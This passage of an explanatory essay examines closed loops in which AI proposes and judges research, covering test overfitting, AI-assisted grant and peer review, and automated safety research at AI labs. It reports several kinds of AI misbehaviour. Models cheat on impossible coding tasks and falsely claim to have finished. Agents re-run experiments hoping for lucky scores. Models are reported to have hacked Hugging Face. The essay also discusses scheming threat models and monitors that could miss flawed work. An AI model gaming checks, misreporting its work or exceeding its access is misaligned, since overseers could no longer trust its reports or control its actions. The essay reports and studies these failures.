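| Mathematical reasoning (points) | 11.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| Writing better prompts (points) | 9.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

The random changes came from a fixed list that the model had suggested in the first round. They achieved only about half the gain of the model's later, adaptive suggestions inside the loop, but did nearly as well on the held-out tests. Much of what the model seemed to learn over 300 rounds was therefore how to do well on one particular test.

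Even real improvements may lose some of their gain on a different test, so the researchers measured this loss with 12 changes already known to be good. Those changes kept 93% of their gain on the held-out tests, while eight changes designed only to exploit the loop's test kept 11%. Improvements from the ordinary loops kept 38% to 49%.

### Why a partial check wasn't enough

He and colleagues explain the narrowing in three steps. The model starts out favouring familiar kinds of change. The test then accepts small, reliable adjustments more often than bold changes, which sometimes help a lot but often make things worse. Finally, the model sees what the loop accepted before and suggests more of it. If $\pi(c)$ is how often the model suggests changes of category $c$, and $\alpha(c)$ is how often the test accepts them, the accepted changes follow

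$$\pi(c)\,\alpha(c)$$

This is the same process as in the example of unconventional proposals, except that a test score replaces the AI judge. A closed loop can narrow the range of ideas without a biased judge if some kinds of idea pass its test more easily than others.

Running the code protected the loop from changes that broke the program or lowered the score. It couldn't show whether a change improved the model or just happened to suit the test, and it didn't reward trying something different.

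Some narrowing is normal in any project, since the big improvements often come first and fine adjustments follow. Here, though, it seems to have been costly. He and colleagues' remedy kept the changes more varied, and it achieved much larger held-out gains with almost the same gains inside the loop. It has two main parts, which He and colleagues also tried separately:

| Version, averaged over the four tasks | Share of gains that held up | Fall in number of groups |
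|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 44% | 68% |
| Second test every ten rounds, undoing changes that fail to transfer | 67% | 55% |
| Favouring rare categories and rejecting near-repeats | 71% | 28% |
| Both | 79% | 21% |

Adding a second external check made the results more trustworthy but did little for variety. Acting directly on the proposals improved both, without any additional test. Making the model's word choice more random hardly helped.

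The full remedy kept 74% of its gains on a third set of tests that no part of the system had used, compared with 41% for the ordinary loop.

The experiments used small models, usually with three runs per task. A single run of 1,000 rounds narrowed further, and a small trial on speeding up a data-processing program showed the same pattern.

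## Evidence from grant and conference records

Outside automated research systems, people still decide which grants to fund and which papers to accept, but many applicants, authors and reviewers now write with AI. In US grant records, AI-assisted proposals appear to stay closer to recently funded work, and human reviewers at one agency may favour them. At machine-learning conferences, most of the apparent favouritism of AI-using reviewers towards AI-using authors disappears in a fairer comparison. Nearly all the evidence depends on estimates of AI use from word choice, which are rough for any single document.

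### Estimating AI use from word choice

Language models use some words much more often than people do. Suppose a word appears in 1% of the sentences that people write and 11% of the sentences that a model writes. If a model wrote a share $\alpha$ of the sentences in a batch of documents, the share containing the word should be

$$0.01\,(1-\alpha) + 0.11\,\alpha$$

If the word appears in 3% of the sentences, $\alpha$ is 20%.

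Liang and colleagues developed a method that does this with many words and finds the $\alpha$ that best fits the text. It works best on large batches of documents. From the example word alone, the estimate for a ten-sentence abstract would be 90% if the word appeared once and zero if it didn't appear. Using many words makes the estimate for one document steadier, though still imprecise.

### AI-assisted proposals are more conventional

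Few researchers get to study rejected proposals, because funders keep them confidential. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, obtained them from two large US universities. The universities supplied every proposal with a start date from 2021 to 2025 that they had sent to the NIH or the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine. Qian and colleagues also analysed all the awards the two agencies made public for the same years.

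To learn what AI-assisted abstracts look like, researchers took 6,000 NSF grant abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had an OpenAI model reduce each one to bullet points and then write it up again. They did the same with NIH abstracts, and used the differences in vocabulary between originals and rewrites to estimate $\alpha$, the share of AI text, in later abstracts. AI use rose steeply from 2023, and the abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no AI text and another centred on 10% to 15%.

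Qian and colleagues then measured each abstract's semantic distinctiveness. They calculated the average distance between its embedding and those of all grants the same agency had funded in the previous year, and ranked the results from 0 to 100 within each year. The table shows how outcomes changed with every extra 10 percentage points of estimated AI text.

| | Documents | Change in distinctiveness rank | Change in chance of funding |
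|---|---|---|---|
| NSF proposals | 1,600 | −1.2 | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| NIH proposals | 4,100 | −2.3 | +1.9 points |
| NSF awards | 57,000 | −1.8 | |
| NIH awards | 74,000 | −2.4 | |

Qian and colleagues mostly report their results by comparing low AI use (the 25th percentile) with high AI use (the 75th). Among awards, high use was associated with lower distinctiveness, by about 5 points at the NSF and 4 at the NIH. An NSF award in the middle of the ranking would drop from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. This is a modest change for one grant, but it could add up if most applicants moved from low to high use.

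These estimates compare each investigator's grants with the same investigator's other grants, after adjusting for year, field and the amount of money. The result therefore can't be explained by cautious scientists using AI more than others do. But scientists also choose which proposals to write with AI. Someone might write an ambitious new proposal by hand and let a chatbot draft the renewal of an old project, which would resemble funded work with or without AI.

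A lower rank also doesn't have to mean a less original idea. When a model rewrites an abstract, it may replace unusual phrasing with standard phrasing, which could move the abstract's embedding closer to those of other grants even if the project stays the same. Qian and colleagues could test this with material they already have, by comparing the distinctiveness of the 2021 abstracts with that of the AI rewrites. Any fall would come from the wording alone. Their robustness checks don't include this comparison, but they do show that the results hold with a different distance measure and with two years of earlier grants instead of one.

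The checks also don't include a test on abstracts from before ChatGPT. If a high $\alpha$ already went with low distinctiveness in those abstracts, the method would be picking up a conventional writing style that some people already had. Qian and colleagues did remove 139 promotional words, and the estimates of AI use barely changed.

### Human reviewers may reward them

At the NIH, moving from low to high AI use was associated with an increase of about 4 percentage points in the chance of funding. At the NSF, the chance did not change significantly. The article appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026), a summary from the team's business school, gives the same NIH figure.

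The NIH forbids its reviewers to use generative AI. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian says that, to his team's knowledge, both agencies rely on human review. Some reviewers may break the rule, but the result doesn't require AI judges, because people can reward conventional, AI-assisted proposals on their own. Applicants who notice will write more of them. Banning AI from reviewing therefore doesn't rule out feedback that narrows research.

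The evidence that the NIH rewards AI use is weaker than it looks from the headline figure. Across all applicants, the association between AI use and success is small and not statistically significant. The advantage appears only when each investigator's proposals are compared with one another. Weaker applicants may use more AI, which would hide its benefit in the overall figures. Alternatively, investigators may use AI on the proposals that were already most likely to win.

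The NIH results may also be less precise than reported. The analysis grows from 1,783 observations to 5,632 as Qian and colleagues add fields and investigators, apparently because a proposal with several fields or investigators is counted several times. Their error margins account for repeated appearances by one investigator, but not for one proposal that appears under several investigators.

The contrast between the agencies is uncertain too. Kellogg Insight reports that it persisted when the team looked only at biomedical research, so it doesn't seem to come from the agencies funding different subjects. But the NSF estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a loss of about 1.6 points to a gain of 2.1 for every extra 10 points of AI text. That range includes the NIH's gain of 1.9, so the NSF might reward AI-assisted proposals just as much.

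Even if the reward is real, Qian and colleagues haven't shown that reviewers liked these proposals because they were conventional. Reviewers might have liked them because AI made them clearer. Qian suggests that NIH reviewers may prefer incremental projects that reliably produce papers, but calls this speculation. Researchers could test this directly by checking whether, among proposals with similar AI use, the less distinctive ones won more often.

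A rough calculation suggests that this kind of selection adds little narrowing in one round. Suppose half of all NIH proposals use AI heavily and rank 5 points lower on distinctiveness than the rest, and reviewers fund 24% of them and 20% of the others. AI-heavy proposals then make up 54.5% of the winners, which lowers the average rank of funded work by only about 0.2 points compared with a random draw. AI use in writing would cause far more of the narrowing than reviewers' choices. The calculation leaves out any preference for conventional work that is unrelated to AI, and the effect would grow if applicants kept copying the winners.

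Qian and colleagues also counted the papers from awards starting in 2023 and 2024. At the NIH, high AI use was associated with about 5% more papers, but with no significant increase in papers among the most cited 5% or 1%. The NSF data showed no clear difference in either. Qian and colleagues suggest that AI speeds up writing more than it speeds up experiments. It is too early to say that AI-assisted grants produce fewer breakthroughs, because the citation counts stop in November 2025 and, as Wang and colleagues found, novel papers take years to gather citations.

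### More applications and more AI vocabulary

The change extends beyond two agencies. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) counted how often 68 words and phrases that language models overuse appeared in 221,425 abstracts of funded grants from late 2017 to mid-2026. The abstracts came from the NSF, the NIH and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public funder.

| Marker words per 100,000 words | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Increase |
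|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 274.7 | 417.1 | 51.9% |
| NIH | 266.6 | 339.3 | 27.3% |
| UKRI | 224.1 | 344.3 | 53.6% |

At the NSF's rates, a 400-word abstract would have contained about 1.1 of these expressions before ChatGPT and 1.7 afterwards. This difference is clear across tens of thousands of abstracts but too small to show whether a particular applicant used AI. The length of abstracts and sentences hardly changed, so longer writing doesn't explain the increase. At the NSF, the increase was largest in applied technology and computing and smallest in areas such as the geosciences. At UKRI, the arts and humanities had some of the smallest increases.

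Naser also set cut-offs for the number of markers that few abstracts exceeded before ChatGPT, and estimated how many more exceeded them afterwards. The excess was 4.0% to 8.4% at the NSF, 1.4% to 3.7% at the NIH and 2.8% to 6.8% at UKRI, depending on the cut-off. He treats these as minimum figures for substantial AI assistance, assuming that human writing style would otherwise have stayed the same.

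According to RoRI, applications to 12 funders rose by 57% between the launch of ChatGPT and late 2025. If a funder's budget stayed the same, an increase of that size would lower the share of applications it could fund from 20% to less than 13%.

Nobody can yet pinpoint how much AI has contributed to the rise in applications, according to Rees and Wilsdon, who reported it (*Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, Times Higher Education). AI makes applications much easier to write, but researchers might also apply more often because money has become harder to get elsewhere. Comparing fields that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late would help separate these explanations, although those fields may differ in other ways.

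Rees and Wilsdon expect reviewers to face so many good applications that their choices become largely arbitrary. Arbitrary choices would waste good ideas, but they wouldn't consistently favour conventional ones. The range of research would narrow faster if overloaded reviewers relied on a shared AI judge, or on the surface signs of quality that Liu and colleagues describe in their model of peer review.

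### AI tools and the range of research topics

The broadest evidence on narrowing is based on published papers and a much wider definition of AI. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify AI-assisted research among 41.3 million papers. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1 when checked against expert-labelled papers.

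Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became team leaders more than a year earlier. But the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that, across science as a whole, AI use was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics studied and a 22% fall in engagement between scientists.

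Most of this evidence can't be about chatbots, although it is often cited that way. Physics World notes that the papers date from 1980 to 2025, and a physicist who trained a small program to classify particle tracks in 2005 would count as using AI. The data also cover only the natural sciences. Hao and colleagues recommend AI systems that help scientists make new observations as well as analyse existing data. If scientists use AI mainly where large datasets already exist, they will crowd into those subjects, which could narrow science even if no AI proposes or evaluates research.

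Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Ambitious scientists with large teams may both adopt AI early and publish more. Some concentration also has benefits, since groups working on the same question can check and extend each other's results.

AI can also broaden research. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which scientists previously had to determine through slow experiments. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Scientists moved towards neglected proteins because AlphaFold gave them information they had lacked. Hill and Stein found no sign yet of a similar shift in early drug development. AI's effect on the range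 of topics therefore seems to depend on whether it makes neglected subjects or already popular ones easier to study.

### Whether AI-assisted reviewers favour AI-assisted papers

Conference records allow a more direct test of the closed loop because they contain both papers and reviews. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, another major machine-learning conference. They classed a paper or review as AI-assisted if its estimated $\alpha$ was above 15%. Their main results come from ICLR in 2024 and 2025, because ICLR also publishes the papers it rejects.

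| Average score out of 10 | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews were kinder to both kinds of paper, but 0.38 points kinder to AI-assisted ones. To adjust for research area, Sharma and colleagues fitted the equation

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X + \beta_2 T + \beta_3 XT + \text{research area}$$

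where $Y$ is the score. $X$ is 1 for an AI-assisted paper and 0 for a human one, and $T$ does the same for the review. For a human paper, switching to an AI-assisted review adds $\beta_2$ to the score. For an AI-assisted paper it adds $\beta_2 + \beta_3$, so $\beta_3$ measures any special kindness. It came out at 0.376, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.53.

The equation still compares different papers with each other, so it can produce that apparent favouritism even when reviewers agree about each paper. For example, three AI-assisted reviewers and one human might give a good AI-assisted paper a 6, while one AI-assisted reviewer and three humans give a weak AI-assisted paper a 3. The AI-assisted reviews would then average 5.25 and the human ones 3.75.

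Sharma and colleagues removed this problem by comparing scores within each of 10,945 papers that had received both AI-assisted and human reviews. AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than human reviews, by 0.340 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.244 points for human papers. The gap between the two figures was 0.096, down from 0.38, and was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.058).

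They then grouped papers by quality, measured by one randomly chosen human review, which they left out of the comparison. For the weakest papers, AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones. For better papers, the difference was close to zero.

About 52% of the AI-assisted papers in this comparison fell into the lowest quality group, compared with 28% of human papers. If AI-assisted reviewers gave every paper in that group an extra 0.45 points and scored the others normally, they would appear to favour AI-assisted papers by 0.11 points on average. That is enough to explain the remaining gap without any actual favouritism.

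Within the quality groups, no difference between AI-assisted and human papers was significant. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the apparent favouritism comes from general leniency towards weak papers. This is the most plausible reading, but the test could have missed a moderate bias, because each group contained only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers and one review is a noisy measure of quality. Their separate regressions for each group still found a significant effect of about 0.5 points among papers of middling quality, although these regressions again compare different papers.

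The effect also disappeared among accepted papers at all three conferences. This is weaker support than it seems because the scores helped decide which papers were accepted. An AI-assisted paper with one harsh and one generous review may have been rejected, which would remove the kind of disagreement the test is meant to detect.

These records do not establish that AI made the reviewers lenient, either. A reviewer with little time might both use a chatbot and hesitate to recommend rejection. The final scores also reflect discussion among reviewers, though Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that 75% to 81% of reviews stay unchanged.

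### What happens without a human reviewer

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers by itself to separate the model's effect from that of the person using it. Almost all its scores were 6 or 7, whatever the quality of the paper. The weakest papers gained the most from this severe rating compression, because human reviewers had scored them far below 6.

Score compression can also look like favouritism. On ICLR papers from 2025, GPT-4o's scores exceeded human scores by 2.25 points for AI-assisted papers and by 1.62 points for human papers, a gap of 0.625. A judge that gave every paper a 6.5 without reading it would show a larger gap of 0.97 points, because human reviewers in the table above scored AI-assisted papers that much lower than human papers. GPT-4o's gap is therefore not evidence that it recognised or preferred AI writing.

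Reviewers who used AI gave a wider range of scores than GPT-4o did, and their scores matched quality more closely. This may be because they used AI only to polish their own criticisms, or told it to be tougher. But their scores matched the conference's final decision 73.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for human-only reviews.

Metareviews, the final summaries by area chairs, show that AI is not always lenient. Papers with AI-assisted metareviews had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than papers with similar scores and human-written metareviews. For a borderline paper, that would mean about a 55% chance of acceptance instead of 50%. But when GPT-4o wrote metareviews from the existing reviews, it accepted only 44 of 230 papers, while the conference had accepted 107. The area chairs were evidently not just copying such a model's verdicts. They may have used AI more often to write up acceptances,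 which need less explanation than rejections.

### Why a simulation found the opposite

In the *LLM-REVal* simulation, an AI reviewer accepted far more AI-written papers than human-written ones. The real conferences differ from the simulation in several ways, so both results can be true.

People still took part in the real reviews and seem to have corrected some of the model's leniency. The papers also differed, since the simulation's AI papers reported invented results, while the AI-assisted papers that Sharma and colleagues studied came from people with real results to report. Human reviewers rated many of these AI-assisted papers as weak.

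The two studies also tested different things. The simulation tested whether an AI judge gives AI papers higher scores than human papers. Sharma and colleagues tested whether AI-assisted reviewers at real conferences penalized AI-assisted papers less than they should have. Those reviewers still scored AI-assisted papers lower than human ones, 4.78 against 5.37.

A fully automated conference could help AI-written papers even if its judge had no preference for them. If the judge scored all papers within a narrower range, most of the penalty that human reviewers now give weak AI-assisted papers would disappear. But a narrower range can only close the gap between AI and human papers, so it can't explain why AI papers did better in the simulation.

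In the closed loop, leniency towards weak papers has some of the same effects as favouritism towards AI-assisted ones. If AI-assisted papers are more often weak, a lenient judge will also let more of them into the literature. The two problems need different remedies, because hiding signs of AI authorship might reduce favouritism but wouldn't help a judge tell weak papers from strong ones.

### How many reviews AI writes

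Sharma and colleagues classed 26.65% of ICLR 2025 reviews as AI-assisted, up from about 15.5% a year earlier. They classed about 49% of the 2025 metareviews that way, but only 3.31% of the papers.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) reports that Pangram Labs, a company that makes AI-text detectors, estimated that 21% of 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, or about 15,900, were written entirely by AI. The two years' figures aren't a trend, because they come from different detectors and one counts reviews with some AI text, while the other counts only reviews written entirely by AI. AI could have helped to write many more of the ICLR 2026 reviews.

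A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written reviews would misclassify about 600 reviews at ICLR 2026. The same error rate would distort research on papers more, because only 3.31% of papers were classed as AI-assisted. About 30% of those papers would be false positives, compared with about 3% of the reviews classed as AI-assisted at the same conference. The 1% rate is only an illustration, since the true rate varies with the detector and the kind of text.

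Detectors also miss a lot of AI use. Sharma and colleagues cite a survey in which 81% of researchers used language models somewhere in their work, so many of their "human" papers must have been written with some help from AI. Random errors of this kind usually make real differences look smaller, which is another reason not to treat the absence of favouritism as settled. Systematic errors are worse because they can create a difference where none exists. For example, if a detector mistakes conventional human prose for AI writing, AI use will seem to make proposals conventional.

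Another uncertainty is that Sharma and colleagues assessed reviews using reference word frequencies from computer science abstracts, which are written in a different style. This could distort the comparison between papers and reviews, but it is less likely to explain the year-to-year rise in AI-assisted reviews.

Detectors can also become outdated. Qian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to model AI writing in grants that started as late as 2025, and Sharma and colleagues used reference text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Other models may favour different words. In Naser's data, use of the marker words has fallen well below its 2024–2025 peaks at the NSF and UKRI but has kept rising at the NIH. Applicants might be using AI less, or they might have switched to newer models or learned to delete the telltale words. The most recent data may also be incomplete. Naser warns that the word counts alone can't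 distinguish these explanations.

Even a perfect detector of AI text would miss some of the influence that matters most for a closed loop. It would classify a scientist who took an idea from a chatbot but wrote the proposal unaided as using no AI. It would also classify someone as a heavy user if they had an original idea and only asked a chatbot to improve the English.

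## AI developers that use models to propose and judge safety research

AI companies have gone further than funders and conferences by using their models for much of the research behind the next models, including safety research. Having models both propose and judge research could do the most damage in safety research, because an unnoticed mistake might lead a company to release a dangerous system it believes is safe. Some evidence supports the early steps of this argument, but the catastrophic outcome is conjecture, and the papers that raise this risk report no actual harm.

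### From a shared blind spot to a catastrophe

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, make the argument in detail. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and write about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Their argument doesn't require any AI to sabotage the research. A simplified version goes like this:

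1. Developers hand more and more of their research to AI agents, including research on how to make the next model safe.
2. Models help to choose which safety research to do and to assess the results.
3. The models that propose the work and the models that judge it share a blind spot, and human reviewers miss the error too.
4. The developers combine the flawed work into an assessment that the next model is safe, and release it. If the model is capable enough and has harmful goals, the result could be catastrophic.

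Anthropic's figures and experiments show that developers have begun to automate research and to use models in safety work. These models could plausibly share blind spots, since Kim and colleagues found that different models often pick the same wrong answer, but their data came from multiple-choice questions. It is still a prediction that a developer will release a dangerous model after being wrongly assured that it is safe.

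Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch than human ones. Developers train models on human approval, which removes the errors people notice, so the remaining errors are ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent testing whether a model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) might put "scheming test" in a file name, which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

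Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks as evidence that models already produce misleading work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished. But the testers caught these failures, so the figures aren't evidence that such work escapes review.

### How much research the models already do

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026). Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic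 measured.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Anthropic built this index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. If those models overrate AI's contribution, the figure is too high, but a constant bias would have inflated the February figure too, so it probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The 26% covers AI research in general, so the share for safety research could be higher or lower.

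People see very little of this work directly. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for review, of which around 50 reach a person. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so they could easily pass an agent that does nothing forbidden but draws the wrong conclusion from a safety experiment.

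Outsiders have begun to check the companies' claims. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgment.

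Faster research would matter less if safety work sped up equally. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not show whether it does, or whether people can still oversee the research. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and about 12% of its computing power for AI-driven research. These figures give only a hint, because, as Anthropic cautions, safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power.

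### Claude as a safety researcher

The clearest example of models proposing and testing safety work is an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude look for ways to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, freely available models. These included deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each behaviour, the process went like this:

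1. Four agents survey the literature.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel. Each ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its first choice as a short paper, before it has any results.
3. Another copy of Opus 4.8 reads the code and rejects forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores it on three to five public benchmarks.
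5. All five agents can see the results, and each proposes another method. This continues for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop improving.

This is a closed loop, but benchmark scores do most of the selecting. Chen, Wen and Kirchner measure success on each benchmark $b$ by the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

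If a model behaves well on 40% of questions before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across benchmarks, which falls to zero if even one benchmark score fails to improve.

For all ten behaviours, the top method improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the small models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and this damage was not screened out. The check on general ability was too imprecise to reject drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

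For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the behaviours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's summary highlights deception, where Claude closed 85% of the gap and six researchers closed an average of 20%. But Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while Claude's best method was chosen from about 150 attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

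The agents' ideas were narrow, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. This didn't seem to hurt the benchmark scores, which kept rising while the variety of methods declined slightly. In two extra runs, the agents could only use methods that an AI judge rated as sufficiently novel. In a separate open-ended test, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Two runs can't establish much, but they suggest the usual search sometimes misses a better approach.

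Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the Claude agents' records for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had re-run the same model in the hope of a lucky score. The true rate could be higher, because a model may miss a kind of cheating that it treats as acceptable. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the review caught most cases, since such attempts still tend to show up in Opus 4.8's written reasoning.

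Another experiment came closer to the loop that critics fear: Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to fix an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version. The scores came from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in simulated conversations. In the main study, Petri was an independent test of the finished methods. Here Sonnet 5 was working to improve the Petri score itself, so the result gives less assurance that the retrained model would behave well elsewhere.

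### Why success on benchmarks doesn't settle the harder questions

Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose problems that had benchmarks, partly to avoid relying on a fallible human to judge what worked. They acknowledge that the results may not extend to research without benchmarks, that benchmarks are only a proxy for behaviour in real use, and that some dangerous behaviour may be too new or rare to have a benchmark. Another version of the study has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

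In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) groups research by how people check it. Some work aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. Normal science relies on experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasting, people mostly have to rely on "just thinking about it", and their record in this kind of research is much weaker. Carlsmith thinks a lot of safety research is normal science, so he is fairly optimistic about automating it.

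Some of the most important safety questions are harder to test. A developer may want to know whether a model that behaves well in tests would still behave well if it had the power to cause a disaster, but nobody can safely give it that power to find out. Researchers instead study weaker models or artificial situations, then judge how much the results reveal about the real situation. If the model proposing research and the model judging it both overestimate the value of a certain test, they could keep choosing it, and no experiment would correct them.

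Perhaps models that do well on research that is easy to measure will also do well on research that isn't. Carlsmith thinks that studying how models behave on tasks people can check could reveal a lot about how they behave on other tasks, if the models aren't scheming. Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful, because nobody can confirm that a skill has carried over to a harder task without a way to score that task. They suggest testing whether skills carry over by using questions that experts can answer but non-experts can't, or finished research that is too recent for the model to have seen.

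Early results suggest that skills don't carry over automatically. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents worked to improve only one benchmark, they didn't improve on the unseen one, although both were measurable. In Baig and colleagues' test of safety proposals, the best model agreed with experts on only 60% of pairs.

### An attempt to measure conceptual reasoning

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, try to measure how well models reason when they can't run an experiment. The index, by researchers at Redwood Research and Anthropic, combines three tests:

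| Test | What the model does | Weight | Estimated top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against positions on topics such as philosophy and AI risk; the standard is human ratings | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences, which should be logically consistent | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions about decision theory | 20% | 100 |

The highest achievable score on LMCA is about 85, because human ratings are noisy and even an ideal judge wouldn't match them all. The best possible total is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, 73.6. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to approach the LMCA limit in about a year.

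The index tracks progress on a skill that most benchmarks don't measure, but it isn't well suited to finding shared blind spots. Cooper rated all but 16 of LMCA's 1,461 arguments, so a model that shares her mistakes would score higher than one that corrects them. Other experts rated some of the arguments and mostly agreed with her, which makes personal quirks less of a concern but doesn't rule out errors common to the whole field. ACCoRD can detect when a model considers "A and B" more likely than A alone, but a model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. DTBench's questions have definite answers, but the best model already gets 98% of them right.

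### How sound studies can add up to false assurance

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if none of the studies behind it contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence the next model isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose a developer starts with a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no information. The chance of scheming is then

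$$0.1 \times 50\% + 0.9 \times 0.1\% \approx 5\%$$

This is about 50 times higher, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely lower it. Agents can produce such papers quickly, so the evidence could look overwhelming. Narrow selection of proposals makes the problem worse, because the study that would test the theory may never be approved. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how strongly the evidence in a real assessment would overlap.

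METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. It also recommended better staff surveys. Although the report's lack of evidence was not caused by an AI judge, the review shows that an outside reviewer with separate evidence can catch a weak argument, at least while the models are limited enough to test.

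Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the startup Hugging Face. But Ghaffary doesn't connect the attack to safety research that AI had proposed or approved, so it isn't an example of harm from using AI to propose and judge that research.

### The case for using AI anyway

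Defenders of automation can point out that people still set the priorities. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose the ten behaviours and the benchmarks themselves, and a person supervises the work that Claude "leads". The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI makes research far more efficient but people still control its direction. Anthropic believes it is on this path.

People who choose the direction of research may still be unable to check the results. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Bowkis and colleagues expect people to eventually act like a funding body, allocating resources and judging finished work. People would then have the same difficulty as grant reviewers, with far more proposals to read.

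Real use also exposes some errors. If a fix for sycophancy fails, millions of users may notice, and the developer can try again. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects itself in this way. Nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. The disagreement is about whether dangerous AI behaviour will appear in small, harmless forms first. If it does, a cautious release to a few users could reveal a mistaken safety assessment in time. But such a release would not expose a model that misbehaves only when it has a real chance of gaining power.

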